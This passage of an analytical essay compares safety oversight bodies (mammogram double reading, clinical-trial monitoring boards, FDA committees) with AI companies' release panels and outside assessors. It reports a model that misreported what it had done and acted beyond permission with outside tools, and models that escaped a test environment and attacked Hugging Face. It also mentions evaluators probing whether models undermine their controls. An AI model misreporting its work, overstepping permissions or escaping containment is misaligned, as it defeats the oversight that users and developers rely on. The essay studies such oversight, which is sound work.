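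Many European screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. Neither radiologist knew the other's opinion, and either could have the woman recalled for more tests.

| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
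| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of false alarms by 23%. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of a panel that stops a release whenever one member objects. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient.

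The two radiologists seem to have missed many of the same cancers. The women had 866 known cancers, including those discovered over the next two years. The first reader found 71% of them, and the second found only a third of the 250 that the first had missed. Some of those 250 were probably invisible at the time of screening and others were hard to see, so shared training is only one possible explanation for the overlap.

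The mammographers who took the images caught a few more cancers. They also noted whether they would recall each woman, and a supervising radiologist looked again at the women whom only the mammographer had flagged. The radiologist recalled 22 of them, six of whom had cancer. The numbers are tiny, but this is a rare real example of staff outside the main expert group noticing something that two experts had missed, although another expert had to decide which of their concerns to pursue.

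In double reading, sharing the work may still have affected how careful the radiologists were. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net. If a radiologist working alone would have found 13% more cancers than the first reader did, the pair would have had no advantage. A small loss of care is possible, but one as large as the 25% in Cymek's experiment is unlikely, because a lone radiologist could then have found about 821 of the 866 cancers.

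The benefit of double reading was also less clear in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a study of 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, but the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

### What makes a second check independent

English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to study how readers influence each other, with data on 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if the decision was visible and 70% if it was hidden. When the first reader cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference to how often the second reader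 agreed.

Second readers therefore seem to have followed the first reader's decisions to recall women, but not decisions against recall. After a third reader or a group had settled any disagreements, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first reader's decision and 3.96% when it was hidden. They found about the same share of cancers either way. Some of the difference in recalls may reflect the centres themselves, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind, and the second reader could not have influenced those decisions.

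Hiding the first reader's answer from the second mattered more in a Dutch programme that did not use a third reader to settle disagreements. Cooper and colleagues report that the programme detected 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when the second reader could see the first answer, though blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps.

But hiding answers is not enough to make people work hard. Cymek's participants couldn't see their partners' checks either, and they still checked less. One difference is that a radiologist must record a decision on every mammogram, while a participant in the plant experiment could let a diagnosis pass without doing anything. Radiologists are also professionals whose mistakes can kill patients. No experiment seems to have separated the effects of these two differences, but a panel could require each member to record an answer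 on every major hazard before seeing anyone else's.

### Small boards with a narrow duty

Members of data and safety monitoring boards (DSMBs) are less able to contribute little without being noticed. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) reports that the boards commonly have three to eight members. The recorded IRB meetings where most members said little had a median attendance of 16. A DSMB also has a narrow main duty, which is to judge whether it is still ethical to continue the trial as planned.

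Grant and colleagues wrote the report for a British project called DAMOCLES, which reviewed the research on these boards, surveyed trials and interviewed experienced members. They found that only a minority of trials had a board, though the number was growing. Experts generally agreed that boards should have an independent core of clinicians and statisticians, as CTTI also recommends, but not on whether to include ethicists or patient representatives. Boards usually decided by consensus.

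FDA's draft guidance recommends a similar core, and suggests considering an ethicist who understands trials when the risks are unusually high or the results could broadly affect public health. FDA says people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable because they may not judge the data objectively. An AI company that adopted this rule might exclude some of the committed critics whom supporters of mixed panels would most like to include.

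A DSMB needs a statistician because it checks the results repeatedly. If a treatment has no effect and the board applies the usual 5% significance test at each of five evenly spaced looks, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference by luck. A cardiologist can say whether a drug could plausibly have caused a death, but may not know how often chance alone would produce the pattern the board sees.

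The FDA also separates the statistician who votes from the one who prepares the board's reports. The equivalent for an AI panel would be to have one engineer run the tests and another judge them.

### How a stopping boundary works

Statisticians usually handle repeated looks at trial data by setting a stopping boundary, a level of evidence the results must reach before the board recommends stopping. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence early in a trial and less towards the end.

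Suppose a trial has two equal groups and expects 100 deaths in total, and the board looks at the results after every 20 deaths. If one group has had *a* deaths and the other *b*, a simple measure of the gap is *z* = (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*). With an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for five looks, *z* crosses the boundary at look *k* if it reaches 2.04 × √(5/*k*) in either direction. This boundary keeps the total risk of a false alarm across all five looks at 5%.

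| Look | Deaths so far | *z* needed | Equivalent significance level | Smallest gap that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | None |
| 2 | 40 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 31 deaths to 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 41 to 19 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 51 to 29 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 61 to 39 |

In this example, the board needs a gap of 22 deaths to stop the trial at any look. At the first look, even 20 deaths to none would fall short. If the split were 15 to 5 in the new drug's favour, the difference would be significant on an ordinary test, and an enthusiastic member might want to stop the trial and give everyone the drug. The rest of the board could refuse by pointing to the boundary, which they had agreed on before anyone knew the results.

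Boards can still be tempted by a pattern they did not plan to look for. Grant and colleagues describe an American trial in the 1980s of steroids for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The results reached the boundary for concluding that steroids made no difference to deaths, but the board wanted to continue the trial because deaths were 75% lower with steroids in a subgroup of 51 patients. A second committee disagreed, pointing out that the apparent benefit was based on only eight deaths, and two independent reviewers supported the second committee.

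The same boundary can be far too strict for deciding whether to stop a trial for harm. In the example, a board that followed it mechanically would let the trial continue after 30 deaths on the new drug and 10 on the old one. The FDA notes that boards usually require less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. Boards have to judge how much less by weighing missed hazards against false alarms, because statistics alone cannot determine it.

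### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

One of the best-documented DSMB decisions concerns drugs that most cardiologists expected to save lives. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if they have certain irregular heartbeats. By the 1980s, doctors were prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats very effectively. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up a trial to test whether those drugs and a third, moricizine, also prevented deaths.

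DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe what the trial's data monitoring board knew at each stage. The researchers had designed the trial to test only for benefit. Before any patients joined, the board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm, although it did not expect to need one.

| Date | What the board saw | What the board did |
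|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | The trial plan | Added a boundary for harm |
| September 1988 | 3 sudden deaths on "Drug X" and 19 on "Drug Y" | Made no recommendation |
| 2 March 1989 | Updated results, with the treatments identified | Asked for checks on the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths |
| 16–17 April 1989 | 33 sudden deaths on encainide or flecainide and 9 on placebo | Recommended stopping both drugs |

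In September 1988 the board did not know whether Drug Y was the treatment or the placebo. It had chosen not to know so that it would stay objective, and it could have asked at any time. It decided not to ask because there had been few deaths and the trial was about long-term use. But the treatment was saving lives if Drug Y was the placebo, and killing people if Drug Y was the treatment. A board that doesn't know which is true cannot accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

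Grant and colleagues concluded that the disadvantages of this kind of blinding seem to outweigh the advantages. The mammogram studies don't contradict this, because a radiologist who can't see a colleague's opinion still has the whole image, whereas the board was missing part of the evidence.

The board had planned to meet again after six months. The trial's coordinating centre was checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap had grown. The board learned which treatment was which on 2 March but waited until its scheduled April meeting to make a recommendation, and had the data checked in the meantime.

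Those checks mattered because deaths could take months to reach the database. The September count of 3 against 19 had already crossed the boundary for harm, but it was missing ten other sudden deaths. The complete count of 10 against 22 would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the missing deaths would later have weakened its evidence for stopping.

The choice of boundary mattered a great deal. The board had revised its estimate of the trial's total sudden deaths to about 300. With that total, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for five looks would have required a gap of about 35 deaths, and even in April the gap was only 24. The trial's own boundary was easier to reach early on, and the board treated it as advice.

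In the final figures reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died or had a cardiac arrest after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The board had stopped the two drugs when only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred.

The board let the trial of moricizine continue, since few patients had taken that drug and the early results slightly favoured it. In the original design, every patient first took an active drug for a short trial period, so nobody could tell whether the deaths in that period were unusual. The researchers fixed this by starting half of the patients on a placebo. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly in the first two weeks on moricizine, compared with three on placebo. The board voted to continue for another three months, then recommended stopping when the count reached 15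 against three.

The board's members could reach these decisions without being wiser than other cardiologists because they had a comparison that could prove the profession wrong and had agreed in advance to look for harm. DeMets and Friedman do not say which member proposed the harm boundary, so we can't tell from this case whether the decisions depended on a statistician, a cardiologist or anyone else.

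### Does membership affect a board's decisions?

No published study seems to have tested whether a DSMB's membership affects the quality of its decisions. In 2005 Grant and colleagues listed subjects that needed research, including the size and membership of boards and the effect of adding ethicists or consumers.

The DAMOCLES team also searched for lessons from research on small groups, identifying 3,194 review articles and keeping 57. Most of the experiments involved students solving puzzles with known answers, such as calculating a horse trader's profit, whereas a DSMB has to weigh risks without a demonstrably correct answer. The team concluded that boards would probably make fewer errors if every member took part and if they reviewed the evidence thoroughly and considered each option systematically. This advice concerns how a board works and would apply to almost any membership.

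Boards of similar experts can also disagree. In July 2002 an American board stopped a large trial of hormone replacement therapy because it considered the evidence convincing enough to help women decide whether to take the treatment. The board of a similar British trial reviewed those results and recommended continuing because it thought the risks and benefits were still too uncertain. Researchers would therefore need to compare many boards to separate the effect of membership from ordinary differences of opinion.

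### What an AI panel would need

AI release panels usually lack three things that helped the heart trial's board: a control group, a reliable count of harms and an agreed level of harm at which to stop. The FDA explains that when an event also happens without the treatment, only a comparison with a control group can show whether the treatment makes it more common. Self-harm among chatbot users is such an event, since some users would harm themselves even without a chatbot.

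A company could create a control group by giving a new version to a random half of its users first. Suppose 100 in every million users would harm themselves during the test anyway, and the new version raises this to 120. With a million users, the expected counts would be 60 in the group with the new version and 50 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten million, they would be 600 and 500, giving a *z* of about 3. A large company could therefore detect the problem if it knew about every case. In practice it would miss most of them because it doesn't see what happens to each user, whereas doctors in a clinical trial follow each patient.

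Companies set some limits in advance, such as the test scores at which OpenAI considers whether a model has reached a danger level. But a test score is only a stand-in for harm, and a stand-in can mislead. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide reduced irregular heartbeats, which were used as a stand-in for death, but increased the number of patients who died.

A staged release also doesn't address the catastrophic risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because a panel should not wait for even one biological attack, and an attack could kill people in both groups. A panel has to decide on these risks using tests and expert judgement. A DSMB's methods suit more common harms and would work best if the panel kept meeting after release.

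### Experiments on care and membership

Researchers could test whether sharing a decision makes AI reviewers less careful by using the same mix of safe files and files with planted flaws as in the proposed test of mixed panels. One group of reviewers would work alone, a second would have partners and expect only a joint result, and a third would have partners but expect individual feedback. If a lone reviewer finds 30% of the flaws and sharing cuts this by a quarter, as in Cymek's experiment, the study would need about 540 verdicts on flawed files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would therefore need 27 reviewers with 20 flawed files each, or more if some reviewers are much better than others.

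Old clinical trials could help test whether a board's membership affects its decisions. Researchers could disguise the interim results of finished trials and give them to boards that differ in one seat, for example with a patient representative in place of a second cardiologist. They would include some trials where early signs of harm proved real and others where they faded. They would need mainly trials that ran to completion, because when a board stops a trial early, nobody learns whether the signs of harm would have lasted. AI companies could run a similar exercise with the safety files of models that have been in use for a year, since users will have exposed some of the hazards by then.

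## Does the panel's advice bind the organisation?

A panel with the right members can notice a hazard, agree about it, and still fail to stop a release. Some critics therefore care less about who sits on an AI company's panel than about whether it can block a release and see the evidence for itself. Many of the complaints about OpenAI's SSC in Not For Private Gain, for example, concern the committee's powers, staff and information.

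Simple arithmetic partly supports these critics. In the earlier example, five engineers caught about 58% of hazards, and adding a physician raised this to about 78% if the others always heard and followed her. Suppose the engineers' panel can block a release, while the mixed panel can only advise. If the company acts on fewer than about three-quarters of the mixed panel's correct warnings, the engineers' panel stops more hazards. Similarly, if the safety file omits the evidence that would reveal half of the hazards, the mixed panel catches only about 39%.

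But a company that gives its panel a veto also has more reason to choose the members well. The physician adds 20 percentage points if the company always acts on the panel's warnings, and only 10 if it acts on half of them.

When a panel has a veto, its false alarms block releases, whereas an executive can overrule a mistaken warning from a panel that only advises. Advice can work better than a veto if the executive overrules the panel mostly when it is wrong, but works worse if this happens mostly when a launch date is near.

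### How often sponsors follow a DSMB

Trial sponsors accept about 97% of recommendations from data and safety monitoring boards (DSMBs), according to *Considerations for Establishing a DSMB*, a guide from PSI CRO, which runs clinical trials. The guide attributes the figure to a CTTI survey. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) says the survey covered 143 board members and organisers, and that the members reported sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. The 97% therefore appears to rest on respondents' recollections rather than trial records.

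Even if the 97% figure is accurate, sponsors could still be rejecting most recommendations to change or stop a trial. A board that finds nothing wrong recommends continuing, which the sponsor wanted to do anyway. Suppose a sponsor receives 100 recommendations, of which 95 are to continue unchanged and five are to change or stop the trial. If it accepted all 95 but only two of the other five, its acceptance rate would be 97%.

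Sponsors do have reasons to listen, because a sponsor that ignores a warning about deaths may face lawsuits and angry regulators if someone finds out. At CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), some participants worried that regulators would never learn that a sponsor had decided not to act on a board's advice. Others worried that a board in direct contact with regulators might send them its recommendation before the sponsor had time to discuss it. Participants also noted that little is public about how boards work, probably because members' duty of confidentiality continues after the trial ends.

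Calis and colleagues recommend that a board send its advice to a leadership group with authority to act on it, rather than to the team running the trial, which may have a stake in continuing it. An AI company could likewise send a panel's advice to someone other than the head of the product.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

FDA advisory committees are much better documented, because they vote in public and the agency's decisions are public too. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 409 meetings of the agency's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. Agreement was much higher for some kinds of vote than for others.

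| Committee's vote | Votes | FDA acted in line with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| For approving a new drug | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against approving a new drug | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| For a new use of a drug | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Against a new use of a drug | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| On withdrawals and safety actions (calculated) | 34 | 29 (85%) |

The FDA thus went against about 4% of votes in favour of a new drug or use, and 28% of votes against one. For someone worried about missed hazards, the 28% matters more than the overall agreement rate of 88%. Some of the approvals that followed negative votes may have been sound, since a company can submit new evidence after the vote, and Daval and colleagues tracked decisions until November 2022.

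An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found the opposite pattern for 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS, it examined 376 meetings and found that FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the committee had supported the product and FDA was stricter.

The two studies cover different years and may have counted delayed decisions differently. If FDA refuses a drug that its committee supported, then approves it two years later, the case could count as a disagreement or an agreement, depending on when the researchers stop counting. The studies therefore don't establish whether FDA is generally more lenient or stricter than its advisers. But the earlier study also found that FDA was less likely than its committees to enact new safety changes, so the agency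 was more lenient on that point.

According to RAPS, Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, suggested in a commentary on the later study that FDA may really be asking its committees what is preventing a drug from being approved right now. If so, a negative vote gives the agency a list of problems to solve. An AI company might treat its panel's objections the same way, which would be useful if it fixed the problems before release but worrying if it only looked for a way round them.

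High agreement also doesn't prove that the votes influenced the FDA. The committees supported 71% of new drugs and the FDA approved 78% of them. If the two had judged each drug independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 62% of the time, but they agreed about 88%. Influence could explain the difference, but so could both having read the same trial results.

FDA has also asked for advice less often. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times each in 2020 and 2021. Votes on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. An agency can keep a high rate of agreement with its committee by not consulting it on the hardest cases, although nobody has shown that FDA did so deliberately.

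### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because they seemed unlikely to succeed. After analysing three more months of data, it found that patients on a high dose in one trial had done better on the main measure, but the other trial had still failed.

In November 2020, FDA consulted its committee on nervous system drugs about aducanumab. Ten of the 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained. According to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, the members were concerned about the conflicting trial results and the risk of swelling in the brain. FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned.

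FDA approved the drug on different grounds from those the committee had considered. It used accelerated approval, a faster route to market for drugs that treat serious diseases. Approval by this route is based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. The surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that FDA had not asked the committee whether a reduction in plaque was a good enough surrogate. Biogen had up to nine years to complete a trial confirming that patients benefited.

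The committee's nearly unanimous vote did not bind FDA, which finally relied on an argument that the committee's expertise had not informed. The encainide and flecainide trial had already shown how badly a surrogate endpoint can mislead. Specialists who had spent a day examining the aducanumab trials were well placed to ask whether amyloid plaque might mislead in the same way.

An AI panel could face the same problem. Suppose a panel advises against releasing a model because its safeguards are weak, and the company then releases it as a "research preview" on the grounds that few people will use it, a claim the panel never assessed. A company could prevent this by returning to the panel whenever the grounds for a decision change. The 2026 review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* notes that the FDA did not reconvene its advisers before most approvals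 of drugs they had voted against.

The committee's view may still have had some effect outside the FDA. European and Japanese regulators refused to approve aducanumab. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials, as *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* recounts. Biogen stopped selling the drug in January 2024, citing a change of priorities and denying any concerns about safety or effectiveness. These bodies could have reached their decisions without the committee. But its public vote gave anyone with power over the drug a reason to look again, which an AI company's confidential panel does not give outsiders.

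Aducanumab is also an unusual case. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the consultancy 3D Communications found FDA agreed with its committees 86% of the time from 2017 to 2022. The consultancy's co-founder called Biogen "sort of an outlier".

### Google, Axon and Microsoft

Nobody has published comparable figures for AI companies, so the evidence comes from a few cases that reached the news.

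The council that Google announced and closed in 2019 was the most varied of these bodies. Its eight proposed members included a mathematician, a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former diplomat, AI researchers, the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the Heritage Foundation's president because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council before it held any of the four meetings planned for that year or gave any advice. The case shows only that a varied membership can lead to a panel's closure before anyone knows whether the panel works.

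Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with a longer record. Its members included legal scholars, technologists, civil rights advocates and people with police experience. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of a drone armed with a Taser.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and members had urged the company not to announce it. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

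The Axon board's vote did not stop the announcement, but the resignations and public criticism probably contributed to the pause. Resigning has serious drawbacks as a way to influence a company, because it works at most once and removes the people who were willing to object. A quieter disagreement about an obscure product might have gone unnoticed. A single decision is also a poor guide to whether a panel matters, since Axon followed one recommendation and disregarded another.

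Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, made up of their own people, which was supposed to review and approve new models before release. In 2024 The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's account that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

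In this case, the panel gave no advice because nobody asked for it. Adding a physician or a lawyer would have made no difference to that test. The panel needed a technical or contractual barrier that kept the model from users until the panel approved it. The test became public only because former insiders talked about it more than a year later.

### The well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI's well-being council has the kind of non-technical expertise that supporters of mixed panels want, but it was set up only to advise. Its members, announced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), included psychologists, a former paediatrician and a computer scientist who studies mental health. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in the announcement. It had already consulted some of the members on how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress,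 and credited them with shaping the tone of the messages.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, the company's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode". All the members opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member referred to users who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

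OpenAI's own tests supported the concern about minors. Its age-estimation system had at times mistaken about 12% of underage users for adults, which could mean up to 12 million people, given about 100 million underage users a week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof.

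In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It added that the feature was still coming.

It is unclear how much the council influenced OpenAI. The company seemed to ignore the council in January, but the final outcome seemed to go the council's way. The council, OpenAI's own staff and the age test all pointed to the same danger, and the company also had a commercial reason for the delay. To separate these influences, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI planned before it heard from the council and why it changed its plans.

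The case offers some support for mixed expertise. Psychologists could explain why an attachment to a chatbot might be dangerous, and engineers could measure how many teenagers the age check would miss. A warning backed by a number is probably harder to dismiss. But the council joined after the chief executive had promised the feature in public, so it could only try to change a decision that others had already made.

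### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done for users. She said it was also more prone to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

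It is unclear whether the SAG recommended this decision, whether the SSC required it, or whether executives decided before either body had to act. The case is evidence for giving a board committee formal power if the SSC forced the company to stop, but if technical staff persuaded the executives, it suggests that a company can heed an internal warning without an outside panel.

Regardless of who made the decision, the known warnings came from people who could test the model themselves. Both faults had technical causes, although they would have harmed ordinary users. A panel of lawyers and physicians who read only a summary might have had no reason to suspect either fault.

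Zico Kolter testified that the SSC has twice formally requested a delay, which suggests that it uses its authority. Unless the committee or OpenAI publishes its reasons, outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee asked for anything before OpenAI released the first Astra model, which the company had rated Critical for cyberattacks.

### Who controls the evidence

A panel with a veto still depends on the people who write its briefings, and at OpenAI those people have changed. Constantin noted that the company disputes the report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but not how the work is divided. Different senior staff are responsible for biological risks, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and all of them report to Jain.

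Assigning each danger to a specialist could help the SAG if that specialist knows more about it than a general team would, but it could also leave gaps. For example, a model might be slightly too helpful to a biologist and slightly too good at breaking into laboratories' computers, and both specialists might fail to see the combination as alarming. Having everyone report to one executive reduces that risk, but it also lets that executive influence everything the panel reads.

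The timing added to outsiders' concern because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An internal panel reviewing such an incident needs evidence from staff who may have made the mistakes that led to it.

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They warned in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, avoid changes that would make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside experts.

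The three had helped produce the evidence that oversight bodies rely on. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases, the documents in which the company argues that a model is safe. Mikita Balesni had worked on tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions.

Their letter gives only their side of a dispute over allegations about a leak to the press, contacts with outsiders and a sensitive email. They deny being the source of the leak and say they believed their outside contacts were part of their jobs. They also say Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, opened the sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. A company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, and an outsider can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI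 had such reasons.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, their effect on other staff could matter to the panels. If a tester leaves a worrying result out of a report because she fears for her job, nobody on the SAG or SSC will know to ask about it. The letter bypassed the management chain, but three people used it only after losing their jobs. Anthropic requires internal feedback to accompany each Risk Report to the board, which gives current staff a safer route if they are willing to write the feedback.

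### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors can provide evidence that management has not selected, but until recently companies controlled much of what these assessors could publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for disclosure.

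In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, later that month, OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before the findings came out. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

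Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.

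Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with Calis and colleagues' recommendations for clinical trials.

| | DSMB under CTTI's recommendations | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Further evidence | Board can order more analyses; sponsor may not restrict them by contract | Transluce can request more access; OpenAI decides |
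| Secrecy of requests | Board need not tell the sponsor | OpenAI knows; Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answer |
| Who sees the full findings | Board sees all results by treatment group; sponsor receives its recommendation | OpenAI and the SSC receive the full report; public version may have redactions |
| Disagreements | Board records them in its minutes | Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the SSC |
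| Power | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial | Reports what it finds |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A DSMB that suspects unreported deaths can have someone look for them, as the heart trial's board did in 1989. If Transluce suspects that a model behaved badly in a part of training it cannot see, OpenAI can refuse to give it access to that part. Publishing the refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI, but readers would still not know what the withheld records contained.

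Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, which protects its independence. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has better terms in some respects. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

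In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter an employee with a serious concern from making contact.

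OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, though he also thinks the company has fallen short of the promise. The pilots had produced no reports by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will change any decisions.

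The four organisations show that reviewers can be independent without having varied expertise. All four specialise in AI, so they bring outside technical knowledge to the SSC but no medical, legal or user experience. They may find that a test for manipulation is too easy to pass, but they are less likely to notice that it never covered the way a lonely teenager talks. Their work could help a mixed panel a great deal, because a physician who cannot judge a test could rely on an assessor who didn't build it.

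### What published votes would show

The AI cases are a biased sample, because the press is more likely to report a warning that a company rejects than one it follows. Suppose panels give companies 100 warnings, and companies follow 90 and reject ten. If the press reports half of the rejected warnings and 2% of the followed ones, the public will hear of about seven cases, five of them rejections. Readers would conclude that companies usually ignore their panels, even though the companies in this example followed 90% of the warnings.

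The bias could also run the other way. A company may announce that it delayed a model for safety but not disclose that it released others against advice. Members who have signed confidentiality agreements may never mention being overruled, and a failure to consult the panel may not prompt a resignation that would make it public. The cases of Axon, Microsoft and OpenAI show that an organisation can bypass or disregard its advisers, but not how often this happens or whether it happens less to panels with particular members.

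Published records would answer part of that question. For each review, a company could release the panel's recommendation, the vote count, the reasons for any dissent, the final decision and who made it. It would also need to disclose the cases it did not send to the panel. Researchers could then calculate separate rates for positive and negative advice, as Daval and colleagues did for the FDA. They could also check whether dissenters turned out to be right, and whether a physician's objections led to changes as often as an engineer's.

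Precise answers would take years. If companies followed 20 of 30 published warnings, the true rate of compliance could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about four-fifths. Comparing mixed panels with uniform ones would take far more cases, and the companies that chose mixed panels might also be the ones most willing to listen. Individual dissents would be useful sooner, because outsiders could check whether the company answered even a single well-argued objection.

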